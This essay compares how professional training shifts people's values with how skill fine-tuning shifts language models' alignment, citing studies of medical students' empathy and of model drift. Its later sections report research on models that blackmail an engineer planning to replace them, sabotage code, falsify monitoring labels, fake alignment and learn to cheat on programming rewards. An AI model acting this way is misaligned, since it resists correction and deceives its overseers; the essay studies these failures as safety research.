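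One study surveyed 39 English police recruits in the second week of training and again nine months later, after they had worked with experienced officers and made arrests. In the second week, the recruits already valued conformity and power more, and independent thought less, than other Britons their age. None of these values changed significantly over the nine months. But with 39 recruits, the study could reliably detect only changes of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed smaller ones.

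The researchers also followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students from their first year to their third. From the start, the psychology students cared more about others' welfare and less about power, and these gaps did not grow significantly. To check whether the students had changed in their first weeks at university, the researchers surveyed 107 people who were fairly sure they would study one of the two subjects but were still 8 to 11 months from starting. They found the same differences, including a gap of 1.29 points on power.

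Some students' values changed along with their career plans. Psychology students who were considering management by their third year came to value power more. Bardi and colleagues could not tell whether the plans had changed the values or the values the plans.

The clearest change was among 151 Poles who had recently moved to Britain. Their values too differed from those of people at home when they arrived, but over the next 18 months they moved closer to those of British people, and the measured overall difference fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change more when more of a person's life changes. A police recruit usually keeps the same home and friends, while a migrant has to adapt to a new language, culture and job. This is plausible, but the migrant study also lasted twice as long as the police study and had almost four times as many participants,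 so it was more likely to detect a change.

### Does medical school reduce empathy?

The best-known evidence that training harms values comes from *The devil is in the third year* (2009), a study of 456 students at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia. Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues gave the students the Jefferson Scale of Physician Empathy when they entered and at the end of each year. The scale has 20 statements about caring for patients, each rated from 1 to 7, for a total of 20 to 140. Scores held steady for two years, fell in the third, when students start working on hospital wards, and stayed low until graduation. Only 121 students identified themselves all five times, but their scores followed the same pattern.

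An earlier study of 419 students in Arkansas, described by American Medical News (2008), used a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions. Scores fell after the first year.

Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010), in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*, reexamined 11 studies published from 2000 to 2008, before the Jefferson study. Researchers usually add up the ratings on an empathy questionnaire, which makes differences look large. For example, a difference of one point per statement becomes 30 points on a questionnaire with 30 statements. Colliver and colleagues used the average rating per statement instead and found changes ranging from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 0.5, with an average loss of 0.2.

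This yardstick can also make a change look too small. A loss of 0.2 points per statement is 4 points on the Jefferson total. In recent studies, that total has a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points, so the loss would be a third to a half of a standard deviation. That is modest but not trivial, provided the students really changed.

Colliver and colleagues doubted that medical students lose empathy during training. In the four studies that gave response rates by year, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the start and end of training. Suppose 50 students in a class of 100 average 6 on an empathy scale and the other 50 average 5, for a class average of 5.5. If 26 of the higher scorers stop answering, the average drops to 5.32 even though nobody has changed. If lower scorers drop out instead, the average rises, which could hide a real decline.

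Colliver and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had checked these questionnaires against what patients experienced. Two of the scales correlated at only about 0.4, which means they shared roughly a sixth of their variation, so it may be misleading to call both of them measures of empathy.

### What newer studies of medical students find

*Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among Chinese medical students* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier reviews covered about 60 studies from 1998 to 2019. Empathy fell in 27, stayed the same in 20 and rose in 13. Declines were more common in studies that followed the same students over time, appearing in 10 of 13.

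Several recent studies of this kind suggest the opposite. *Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays* surveyed 1,667 students in Lausanne, Switzerland. *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training* (Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues, 2025) followed one class at the University of Navarra in Spain. *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?* compared 336 students' scores in their second and fifth years. The table compares these studies' results with those of Li and colleagues, who studied students at Fudan University in Shanghai.

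| Study | Students | Years of training | Change in Jefferson total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trajectories of medical students’ empathy nowadays* | 1,667 | 1 to 6 | +6.8 |
| Díez and colleagues | 90 | 1 to 6 | +7.2 |
| *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?* | 336 | 2 to 5 | +2.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 104 | 1 to 5 | −11.6, at a fixed age |

The large decline at Fudan is hard to interpret because it comes from comparing first-year and fifth-year students of the same age. Students get older as they train, and older students in this study scored higher. The model predicts that a student who starts at 18 and is 22 in the fifth year will lose 5.9 points, but that one who starts at 19 and is 23 in the fifth year will gain 0.7, because students aged 23 to 25 scored 12.3 points higher than those under 20.

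The rise in Lausanne is also uncertain, because each year's average came from partly different students and only about half of those eligible gave usable answers in each survey. But the researchers also tested how well students recognized emotions, using 42 short videos in which actors expressed one of 14 emotions while speaking nonsense sentences. Scores rose steadily through the program, and these scores do not depend on students' opinions of themselves.

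Results can also differ within the same group of students. The University of Chicago's *Study challenges perception that empathy erodes during medical school* describes 2017 research in which students' scores on the Jefferson scale fell, but their empathy rose on another questionnaire and they became better at recognizing emotions.

Recognizing an emotion is a skill, however, and people can use it to deceive as well as to help. Empathic concern, or feeling for people in difficulty, is closer to a value. In *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?*, students' ratings of their own ability to see another person's point of view rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, but their empathic concern did not change significantly (p = 0.08). At Fudan, too, empathy in everyday life stayed stable while Jefferson scores fell. Medical training may therefore affect how students think about their role with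 patients more than how much they care about people in general.

Steady averages could hide changes in individuals. *Empathy and Its Predictive Factors in Undergraduate Health Professional Students* found no overall change, but almost half the students' empathy scores rose and almost half fell. Random variation in how people answer a questionnaire would produce much the same split. It would also make students with low initial scores more likely to gain, as the study found.

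### Economics, law and the military

In 1993, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan asked whether studying economics makes people less cooperative. Students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. About 60 percent of economics majors betrayed their partner, compared with 39 percent of other students. The researchers also asked students about situations such as finding a lost envelope of cash. Over one term, students in a microeconomics class that emphasized self-interest became more cynical in their answers than students in an astronomy class.

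Later studies mostly support selection, meaning that people with different values choose different fields. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier used records from the University of Zurich, where students decide each term whether to give to funds for other students. Some groups of economics and business students gave less from the start, and further study did not widen the gap. Bardi and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Israel, where economics students cared more about their own success and status than other students did, but students finishing their degrees cared no more about these than students just starting.

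Daniele Girardi, Samuel Bowles and colleagues later tested students before and after four different microeconomics courses and compared them with students who took none of the courses. They found no detectable effect on selfishness, whichever version of economics the course taught. Anthony Yezer and colleagues left envelopes containing $10 in classrooms. Students returned 56 percent of the envelopes left in economics classes and 31 percent of those left in other classes. The study used only 32 envelopes in each group, so it does not show that economists are unusually honest, but it is a reason not to rely on games and hypothetical questions alone.

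Kennon Sheldon and Lawrence Krieger (2004) found more change among American law students. During the first year, the students became less happy, and their values shifted from goals such as helping the community toward appearance and image. Those with the highest grades also became more interested in lucrative careers and less in public service. The study followed the same students, so selection is a less likely explanation, but stress may have affected both their mood and their answers about values.

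Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits studied first-year students at Yale Law School, which, unusually, had assigned them to instructors at random. Students whose instructors had a background in economics later put more weight on the total amount of money to be shared, and less on dividing it equally, than students whose instructors came from the humanities. Teachers can therefore influence how students weigh these two values, though the experiment did not show how long the effect lasts.

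Military service may have a more lasting effect. Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2012) followed young German men who had to choose between military and civilian service. Those who chose the military were already less agreeable, meaning less warm and considerate, at school. Training seemed to reduce their agreeableness further, and the difference remained five years later.

Argentina once chose its conscripts by lottery, which allowed Andrés Ertola Navajas and colleagues to compare men who were randomly more or less likely to serve. Decades later, those who had served were more authoritarian and less tolerant. But armies deliberately teach discipline and obedience, so these changes may not have been side effects of learning a skill.

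### The hidden curriculum

Schools also teach unintentionally. Students learn from how senior colleagues behave and from what the institution rewards, and educators call these lessons the "hidden curriculum". In their review *Empathy Decline and Its Reasons*, Neumann, Edelhäuser and colleagues identify the hidden curriculum and the distress of clinical training as likely reasons for lower empathy.

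In 1994, Chris Feudtner and colleagues reported a survey of 665 students at six medical schools in Pennsylvania. Sixty-one percent had seen members of their medical team do something they considered unethical, and 62 percent thought some of their own ethical principles had eroded. Only a little over a third of the students contacted replied, and those troubled by what they saw may have been more likely to reply.

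Peter Ubel and colleagues (2003) asked 401 medical students in the Philadelphia area how important it was to get a woman's permission before students practiced a pelvic examination on her while she was under anesthetic. Students who had finished their obstetrics and gynecology rotation thought permission less important than those who had not, even after the researchers accounted for how long students had been in medical school. This finding resembles the earlier example in which a trainee's category for sharing test results lost the condition that the patient had agreed. Medical students generally all take this rotation, so differences between students who choose it and those who don't are unlikely to explain the result.

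These results suggest that the hospital retaught the value through example. Overwriting through disuse fits less well, because students on this rotation face the question of permission more directly than before. The Jefferson results raise a similar problem, since empathy fell just as students began spending more time with patients. Disuse fits Becker and Geer's account better, because idealism faded when exams left little room for it and returned when students thought about practicing. But their students may have kept the value throughout and simply responded to what each year required.

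It is even harder to tell when people have reconsidered a value for good reasons. On the Jefferson scale, a student's empathy score falls if they agree that physicians should not let strong personal bonds between patients and their families influence them. A student might come to agree because a cynical senior doctor mocked families, or because the student saw relatives pressure a patient into unwanted treatment. The score would fall by the same amount in both cases. Researchers would have to ask students for their reasons and test whether the students' answers changed when those reasons no longer applied.

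### How large and lasting are the changes?

Basic values seem to change little during ordinary professional training. In the general population, Vecchione and colleagues found correlations averaging 0.69 and 0.77 between people's values four years apart, so people who cared more than others about a value usually still did four years later. The police and student studies found no significant average change in the values most relevant to each profession, though the police study was small. Empathy scores change more, often by a quarter to three quarters of a standard deviation, but they rise in some studies and fall in others.

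Few studies follow people for long after training. The decline at Jefferson lasted from the third year to graduation. Colliver and colleagues found that residents (doctors in specialist training) rated themselves about the same as medical students did. The German military study shows that changes in character can outlast the setting that produced them.

### Training that tries to preserve empathy

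Some medical schools have added programs to keep students from losing empathy. *Humanism at heart* evaluated one at Robert Wood Johnson Medical School, where students blogged about their hospital work, talked through difficult events and discussed fiction and film. Among 209 students in two classes, empathy did not decline significantly in the third year. Both classes took the program, however, so there was no similar group to show whether empathy would have fallen without it.

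At Navarra, students attended six four-hour workshops during their last three years. After each workshop, they looked for moments of compassion, or its absence, in their hospital work, wrote about one and discussed it with a tutor. Their Jefferson scores rose by 5.1 points over those years, but the scores had already risen by 2.3 points during the third year, before the workshops began.

An earlier comparison at the same school provides better evidence. Actors playing patients rated the class of 2019, which had taken the program, as more empathetic than the class of 2018, which had not. The two classes' ratings of themselves did not differ significantly, so self-ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

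Randomized trials show that training can raise empathy, at least for a while. Across 36 trials with 3,833 medical students and physicians, training improved both understanding and sharing of other people's feelings by about half a standard deviation. This gain is at least as large as the average decline in the studies Colliver and colleagues examined. But *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a 2026 review, finds more consistent gains in professionals' own ratings and in standardized tests than in what patients experience. Some communication habits lasted, but expressions of empathy declined over time.

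Hojat told American Medical News (2012) that empathy exercises must be a continuing part of medical education for their effect to last. We would expect this from the experiments on interleaving. A first-year course on compassion would be like training on task A before moving on to task B, whereas regular discussion of real cases would review that lesson while students learned new skills.

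## Does training for skills change a language model's values?

Researchers can copy a language model before training it, then compare the copy with the trained model. Any difference between the two comes from the training. Studies of medical students can't isolate the effect of training this way, because students also grow older and some drop out of the survey. Researchers who compare models still have to decide what to measure.

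### How developers instill values and test for them

A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves well, and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or other models judge helpful and harmless. Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as intended. Some companies write down how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behavior, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution.

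Such documents leave many conflicts between principles unresolved. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set one principle against another. Models from four companies prioritized the principles differently, and the researchers found thousands of cases where a specification contradicted itself or allowed several readings. A study of value drift can compare a model with an earlier version, but someone still has to decide which changes are for the worse.

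The simplest test is to send the model harmful requests and count its refusals. Other tests use multiple-choice questions on topics such as accepting shutdown, or open-ended questions whose answers another model grades. The most elaborate are honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. For example, a model that manages a company's email might find material it could use to blackmail the engineer who plans to replace it.

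Refusal tests can't detect dishonesty, and what a model says about being shut down may not match what it does when it can prevent it. Small changes are also hard to measure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. One widely used test has only eight questions, which researchers ask many times.

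### Harmless lessons and fewer refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning aligned models on common instruction data sets made them more willing to help with harmful requests, even when nobody intended this. Training on openly harmful examples reduced safety more.

Fine-tuning on just 100 math problems can make a model's answers to harmful requests more harmful, but the effect varies widely between models. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, scored models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Fine-tuning all the weights on the math problems raised a small Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but a small Llama model's only from 1.11 to 1.38. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the Qwen model's score again rose sharply, while the Llama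 model's did not change.

Refusing is also only one disposition. A model that refuses less often may have become more obedient in general without becoming less honest.

### Fifteen aspects of alignment

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested a much wider range of behavior. They trained four aligned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on either math or programming. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct math answers and code that passed tests. They compared 15 aspects of alignment before and after training, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery, bias, acceptance of correction and power-seeking.

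This gave 60 comparisons, each averaged over the two skills. The researchers counted a result as equivalent if they could be confident it had changed by less than 5 percentage points.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

After supervised fine-tuning, 30 of the models' 60 results got worse, 28 got better and two stayed the same, with changes ranging from −26 to +18 points. Safety, factual accuracy and willingness to stay under human control were often among the most affected. Some of the "better" and "worse" labels are debatable. In the scoring table, a lower rate of accepting modification counts as better, although many people would want a model to accept correction.

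All three shifts under reinforcement learning occurred in the largest Llama model. It became better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it made up facts more often.

As in the earlier experiments on forgetting, learning from its own attempts seems to have kept a model closer to its old behavior. But the comparison was not entirely even, because the supervised runs used learning rates two to four times as high and the reinforcement learning runs included a small KL penalty. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings can prevent much of the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, so such settings might have narrowed this gap. Each combination of model, method and skill also had only one training run.

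Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning in two of the models. Across 112 more detailed measurements, the average change fell from 4.68 points without a penalty to 2.29 with the strongest penalty. The penalty applied only to answers on the math and programming prompts, but it also reduced changes in behavior on unrelated questions. It reversed some improvements as well as the damage.

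Stopping training early would probably not have prevented the drift. During math training, one Qwen model's instruction-following score had already fallen 7.4 points by the first check, and it was down 11.8 points by the end. In some cases flattery increased and then fell partway back, but the model's internal signals kept moving away from their starting point.

The researchers measured those signals using pairs of examples that differed in one trait, such as power-seeking. They averaged the model's internal activity for each side of the pairs and measured the distance between the two averages. Supervised fine-tuning shrank this distance for several traits, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved it. Changes in distance correlated with changes in behavior, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value. However, many of the data points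 came from successive stages of the same training runs, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent points would be.

### A change hidden by reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kaplan found that this reasoning can keep a test from detecting a change in values. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason this way, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The test described 30 situations, each worded in six ways, in which a model could seek more resources, access or independence than its task required.

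The table shows the percentage-point difference in how often the model gave the aligned answer, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason first, fell by 18.6 points at 75 percent harmful and 30.6 at 100 percent.

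Less than 2 percent of the Qwen model's replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model did not seem to be hiding bad intentions. A few sentences of reasoning cut the drop at 75 percent harmful from 21 points to 5. A string of dots in place of reasoning also seemed to help a little, though that result is less certain.

Kaplan suggests the training may mainly have changed how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training another chance to influence the answer. Either way, the protection depends on a reasoning setting that operators often turn down to save time and money, so Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off.

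In this experiment, Kaplan deliberately trained some copies on bad advice, so the copies trained only on correct advice are a better guide to ordinary skill training. They were not detectably less aligned on the self-interest questions, but with reasoning off, the Qwen copy's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the original model's. The Llama copy's rate was 19 points lower. These figures come from only 35 requests, and Kaplan had not planned the comparison in advance, but they agree with Qi and colleagues' findings.

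Training on correct advice also shifted the Qwen model's internal measure of power-seeking, without making its behavior worse. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful advice. An internal measurement can therefore detect that a model has changed, but determining whether the change is harmful requires a comparison with harmless training.

### Why harmless training might weaken refusals

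Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They argue that a value such as refusing harmful requests depends heavily on a few directions in which the weights can move. Elastic weight consolidation would mark these directions as important using the Fisher information matrix.

Springer and colleagues prove that if training moved a model's n weights in a random direction, d sensitive directions would receive an average share of d/n of the movement, measured by squared distance. With 1,000 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one part in a million, so a random update would almost always have little effect along those directions. Actual fine-tuning does more damage than this baseline predicts because its updates follow the structure of the task.

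Even training that starts out harmlessly can turn toward the sensitive directions. After a short time t:

movement of the weights ≈ −t × g + (t²/2) × H × g

Here g is the gradient of the new task's error at the start, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The second term may move the weights in the sensitive directions even if the first does not.

We can see this in the two-weight learner, which solves task A at its starting weights of (0.5, 0.5). Suppose it learns the new skill by practicing two lessons together, one mapping (1, 0) to 0.9 and the other mapping (0, 2) to 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.54, 0.46). The answer on A is still exactly 1, so someone who checked only this step would think the training was safe. The second step moves the weights to (0.576, 0.436), and the answer rises to 1.012. The weights eventually settle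 at (0.9, 0.4), where the answer on A is 1.3.

If the second term pushes the weights in a sensitive direction, their movement in that direction grows with the square of time. The damage grows with the square of the movement, so in early training it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

Calculating this curvature takes too much computation for large models, so Springer and colleagues measured how much the finished weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was larger for the data sets that did more damage, with one exception. When they trained only small added weights, the overlap showed no such clear pattern. The experiments support the idea that safety depends on sensitive directions, but they don't test the fourth-power law. They also don't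 show that damage is inevitable, since the Llama model's score on the math problems didn't change.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied which training examples make a model less safe. They calculated the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly training on that example would change the model's weights. They took 15,000 harmless instructions and trained models on either the 3,000 with the largest gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients, or 3,000 chosen at random. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful prompts.

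| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Many of the examples with large gradients required very short answers where an aligned model would normally give long ones. Training on them also moved the models' outputs closer to those of the original pretrained models, which suggests that it partly undid the alignment training. But the direct evidence for this is weak. Examples with large gradients pushed the weights slightly more toward their pretrained values in the last layer, but not in the middle layers.

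Both explanations describe overwriting, since a math problem or a short answer about geography contains no argument for helping a burglar. To prevent it, Springer and colleagues want methods that track the sensitive directions as they change, while Bach and colleagues leave out the examples with the largest gradients. Training only on the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but skill scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with medium-gradient examples.

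### When narrow bad examples spread

Harmful examples can have much broader effects. In emergent misalignment, a model learns to do something bad in one area and then behaves badly in others. Kaplan describes the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code began saying that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training presented it as serving an educational purpose.

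In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with less than half a percent for copies trained on good advice in the same fields.

These control groups suggest reteaching, because the effect depended on what the examples taught. If training in a narrow field had overwritten good behavior, training on good advice should have done similar damage. Refusals, however, can decline even after training on correct advice, so a model fine-tuned on bad data may suffer reteaching and overwriting at once.

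Vetter and colleagues looked for the cause by breaking the models' internal signals into separate features. Harmful training strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and "uncensored" characters, and weakened features linked to refusal and the assistant's identity. Strengthening one feature in an aligned model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned. Adjusting features in misaligned models could reduce misaligned answers to about 1 percent, so the models could still recover much of their good behavior. The researchers think models learn these characters from ordinary text and that harmful fine-tuning brings them out.

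Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal signals to measure how similar each test question was to the harmful training data. The trained model gave more harmful answers to questions that were more similar to that data, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 experiments. Rewriting the same advice as code, or the same code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. These results look more like interference between overlapping lessons, as in the two-weight learner, than a complete change of character. But a character could be easier to bring out in some situations than in others, so the two explanations may be compatible.

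Giordani argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the training erodes alignment the model already had, and Kaplan agrees. If so, a little good training might quickly restore it, as with savings in psychology. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 40 good examples at first seemed to realign a model, which then stayed aligned through another round of training on bad financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but quick recovery now looks like weaker evidence that the old values survived.

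### Rewards for cheating

Reinforcement learning did little damage in Elcock and colleagues' experiments, which rewarded correct answers, but the outcome can be very different when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. It then became misaligned on six other tests, including tests for sabotage and pretending to be aligned. More safety training on chat prompts made it look safe in chat, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks with tools as an agent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) adds that the broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers used documents to break the model's association between cheating and bad behavior.

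This evidence is the closest match to the example of the salesman whose manager pays him to keep quiet about faults. The developers wanted to teach a skill, but the model learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded, and this affected its behavior beyond the task. Learning from its own attempts doesn't protect a model in such a case, because it cheats in some of those attempts and is rewarded for it.

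### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Values that a model has learned more thoroughly may survive better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in honeypot tests. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

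In an even more efficient set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, without being put in a tempting situation itself. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

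In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. To test whether such gains last, they prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning, mostly on tasks such as math and coding. Another was trained on the constitution documents before the same fine-tuning. It was better aligned than the first and remained so throughout later reinforcement learning.

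This shows that values can survive some skill training. But the later reinforcement learning was meant to make the models less harmful, so we could expect it to support those values. The experiment doesn't show whether the values would survive long training on programming alone. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it.

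Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly how reasons affect what a model learns. They trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. One copy's documents appealed to affordability and the other's to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art and fashion, while the second favored more pro-American political positions.

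The researchers used the same method to teach larger models why an AI should accept being replaced. The table shows how often the models misbehaved in honeypot tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

With enough example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. The researchers also found that explaining the values behind a set of rules made models less likely to twist those rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, this misuse fell from 20 to 2 percent with explanations, and to 12 percent with more detailed rules. The results show that reasons help values spread to new situations, but they don't show that reasons make values last, because the researchers did not then train the models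 on an unrelated skill.

### Small open models and company results

The clearest evidence of drift comes from small open models. Outsiders can repeat these experiments and compare a trained model with a matched copy, but the training is often short and limited to the new material. A company can mix safety examples into its skill training, and research on interleaving suggests this should help. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in these honeypot tests. Its skill training evidently left that behavior intact, but outsiders can't tell what the training changed because they have no matched copy for comparison.

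A good honeypot score can also be misleading. After training on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

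Such failures don't necessarily mean that skill training damaged a model's values. Kutasov and colleagues considered this explanation for the blackmail by Claude 4 models but concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had been in ordinary chat, so the models had not learned how to behave as agents. They cite an improvement in alignment during reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, so the improvement is little evidence about the effects of training for skills.

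## Learning after release: changing weights or keeping notes

The experiments on language models so far have mostly changed the models' weights. A company could instead freeze the weights at release and let the model keep notes on what it learns. This looks safer because fine-tuning for a skill can erode values, but notes change behavior too, and some skills may be hard to learn from notes alone.

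### What released models do now

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a released system can learn: using what came up earlier in the same session, storing information outside the model for later sessions, or changing its weights. The first two are already widely used, while changing weights after release is still a research topic.

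Developers change weights between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a company trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, then later repeats the process with a new version. Conversations with users between releases don't change the weights.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports that agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex have built-in routines for keeping memories and reusable procedures. The researchers gave 17 combinations of model and software 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. The weights stayed frozen, but the agents could keep what they had learned. The best system passed only 47.7 percent of the assignments, even when it could revise failed work once after feedback. This score reflects general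 ability as well as learning, so it doesn't show how much the memories helped.

### How an agent learns from notes

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a memory system made by their own company. After an agent talks with a simulated bank customer, the software sends the agent a success or failure result. The agent then writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", along with a question a future agent might ask when it needs the rule. In later conversations, the agent can search these notes before it acts.

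Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times and could always search the bank's policy documents. Mistral Large succeeded 6.4 percent of the time without notes. With notes, it succeeded 10.3 percent of the time when told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0 percent when also shown the correct actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 39.7 percent with the same corrections. Each model also did better with the other's notes than with none.

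The feedback in this experiment was always right and the same tasks came up repeatedly, which favors notes. But a correct rule helps only if the agent finds and applies it, and when Mistral had learned from corrections and passed a task, it passed again on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time.

Suppose we freeze the two-weight learner after task A, with weights (0.5, 0.5), and give it a notebook. It writes "when the input is (1, 0), answer 0". It now solves both tasks, and deleting the note restores its old behavior exactly. But it still answers 1 to the input (2, 0), where the weights (0, 1) would give 0. A broader note, "when the first input is above zero, answer 0", covers this case but also applies to task A, whose answer falls from 1 to 0. Ordinary training on B would have lowered that answer only to 0.5. Notes can therefore interfere with old behavior even though they don't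 change the weights.

### Comparing notes with weight changes

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two approaches directly. They gave a 9-billion-weight Qwen model 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model learned only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. For in-context learning, its prompt included records of earlier attempts. The researchers scored each task before the model could learn from it, so the scores measure how much earlier tasks helped with later ones. The table gives the best result for each approach.

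| Where the model learned | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context | 49.4% |
| Context and weights, by reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Context gave most of the benefit, and adding reinforcement learning to the best context method helped in only about two thirds of the task sequences. Weight updates could still beat context in other settings. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite an experiment on following instructions under adversarial conditions in which weight updates worked better.

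Learning in context also led the model to increasingly submit answers on the database tasks without first running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of this checking. Checking one's work is close to a value, since a conscientious worker does it in every kind of task, and learning in context reduced it without changing the weights.

Some skills may be too large for notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can keep inventing new fields that build on one another. If they can, he predicts, they will have to change their weights, because no prompt could hold the equivalent of centuries of new knowledge. However, a company could also build such knowledge into the weights between releases. The post suggests that limited, readable updates may be enough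 for most jobs, but perhaps not for research in mathematics or cancer.

### The case for freezing

The best argument for frozen weights is that people can see and undo what an agent learns. If an agent retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove the same lesson from the weights. The weights that support safety also aren't separate from those that support skills. With frozen weights, the results of a safety test also continue to apply to the model people are using, at least when it has no notes.

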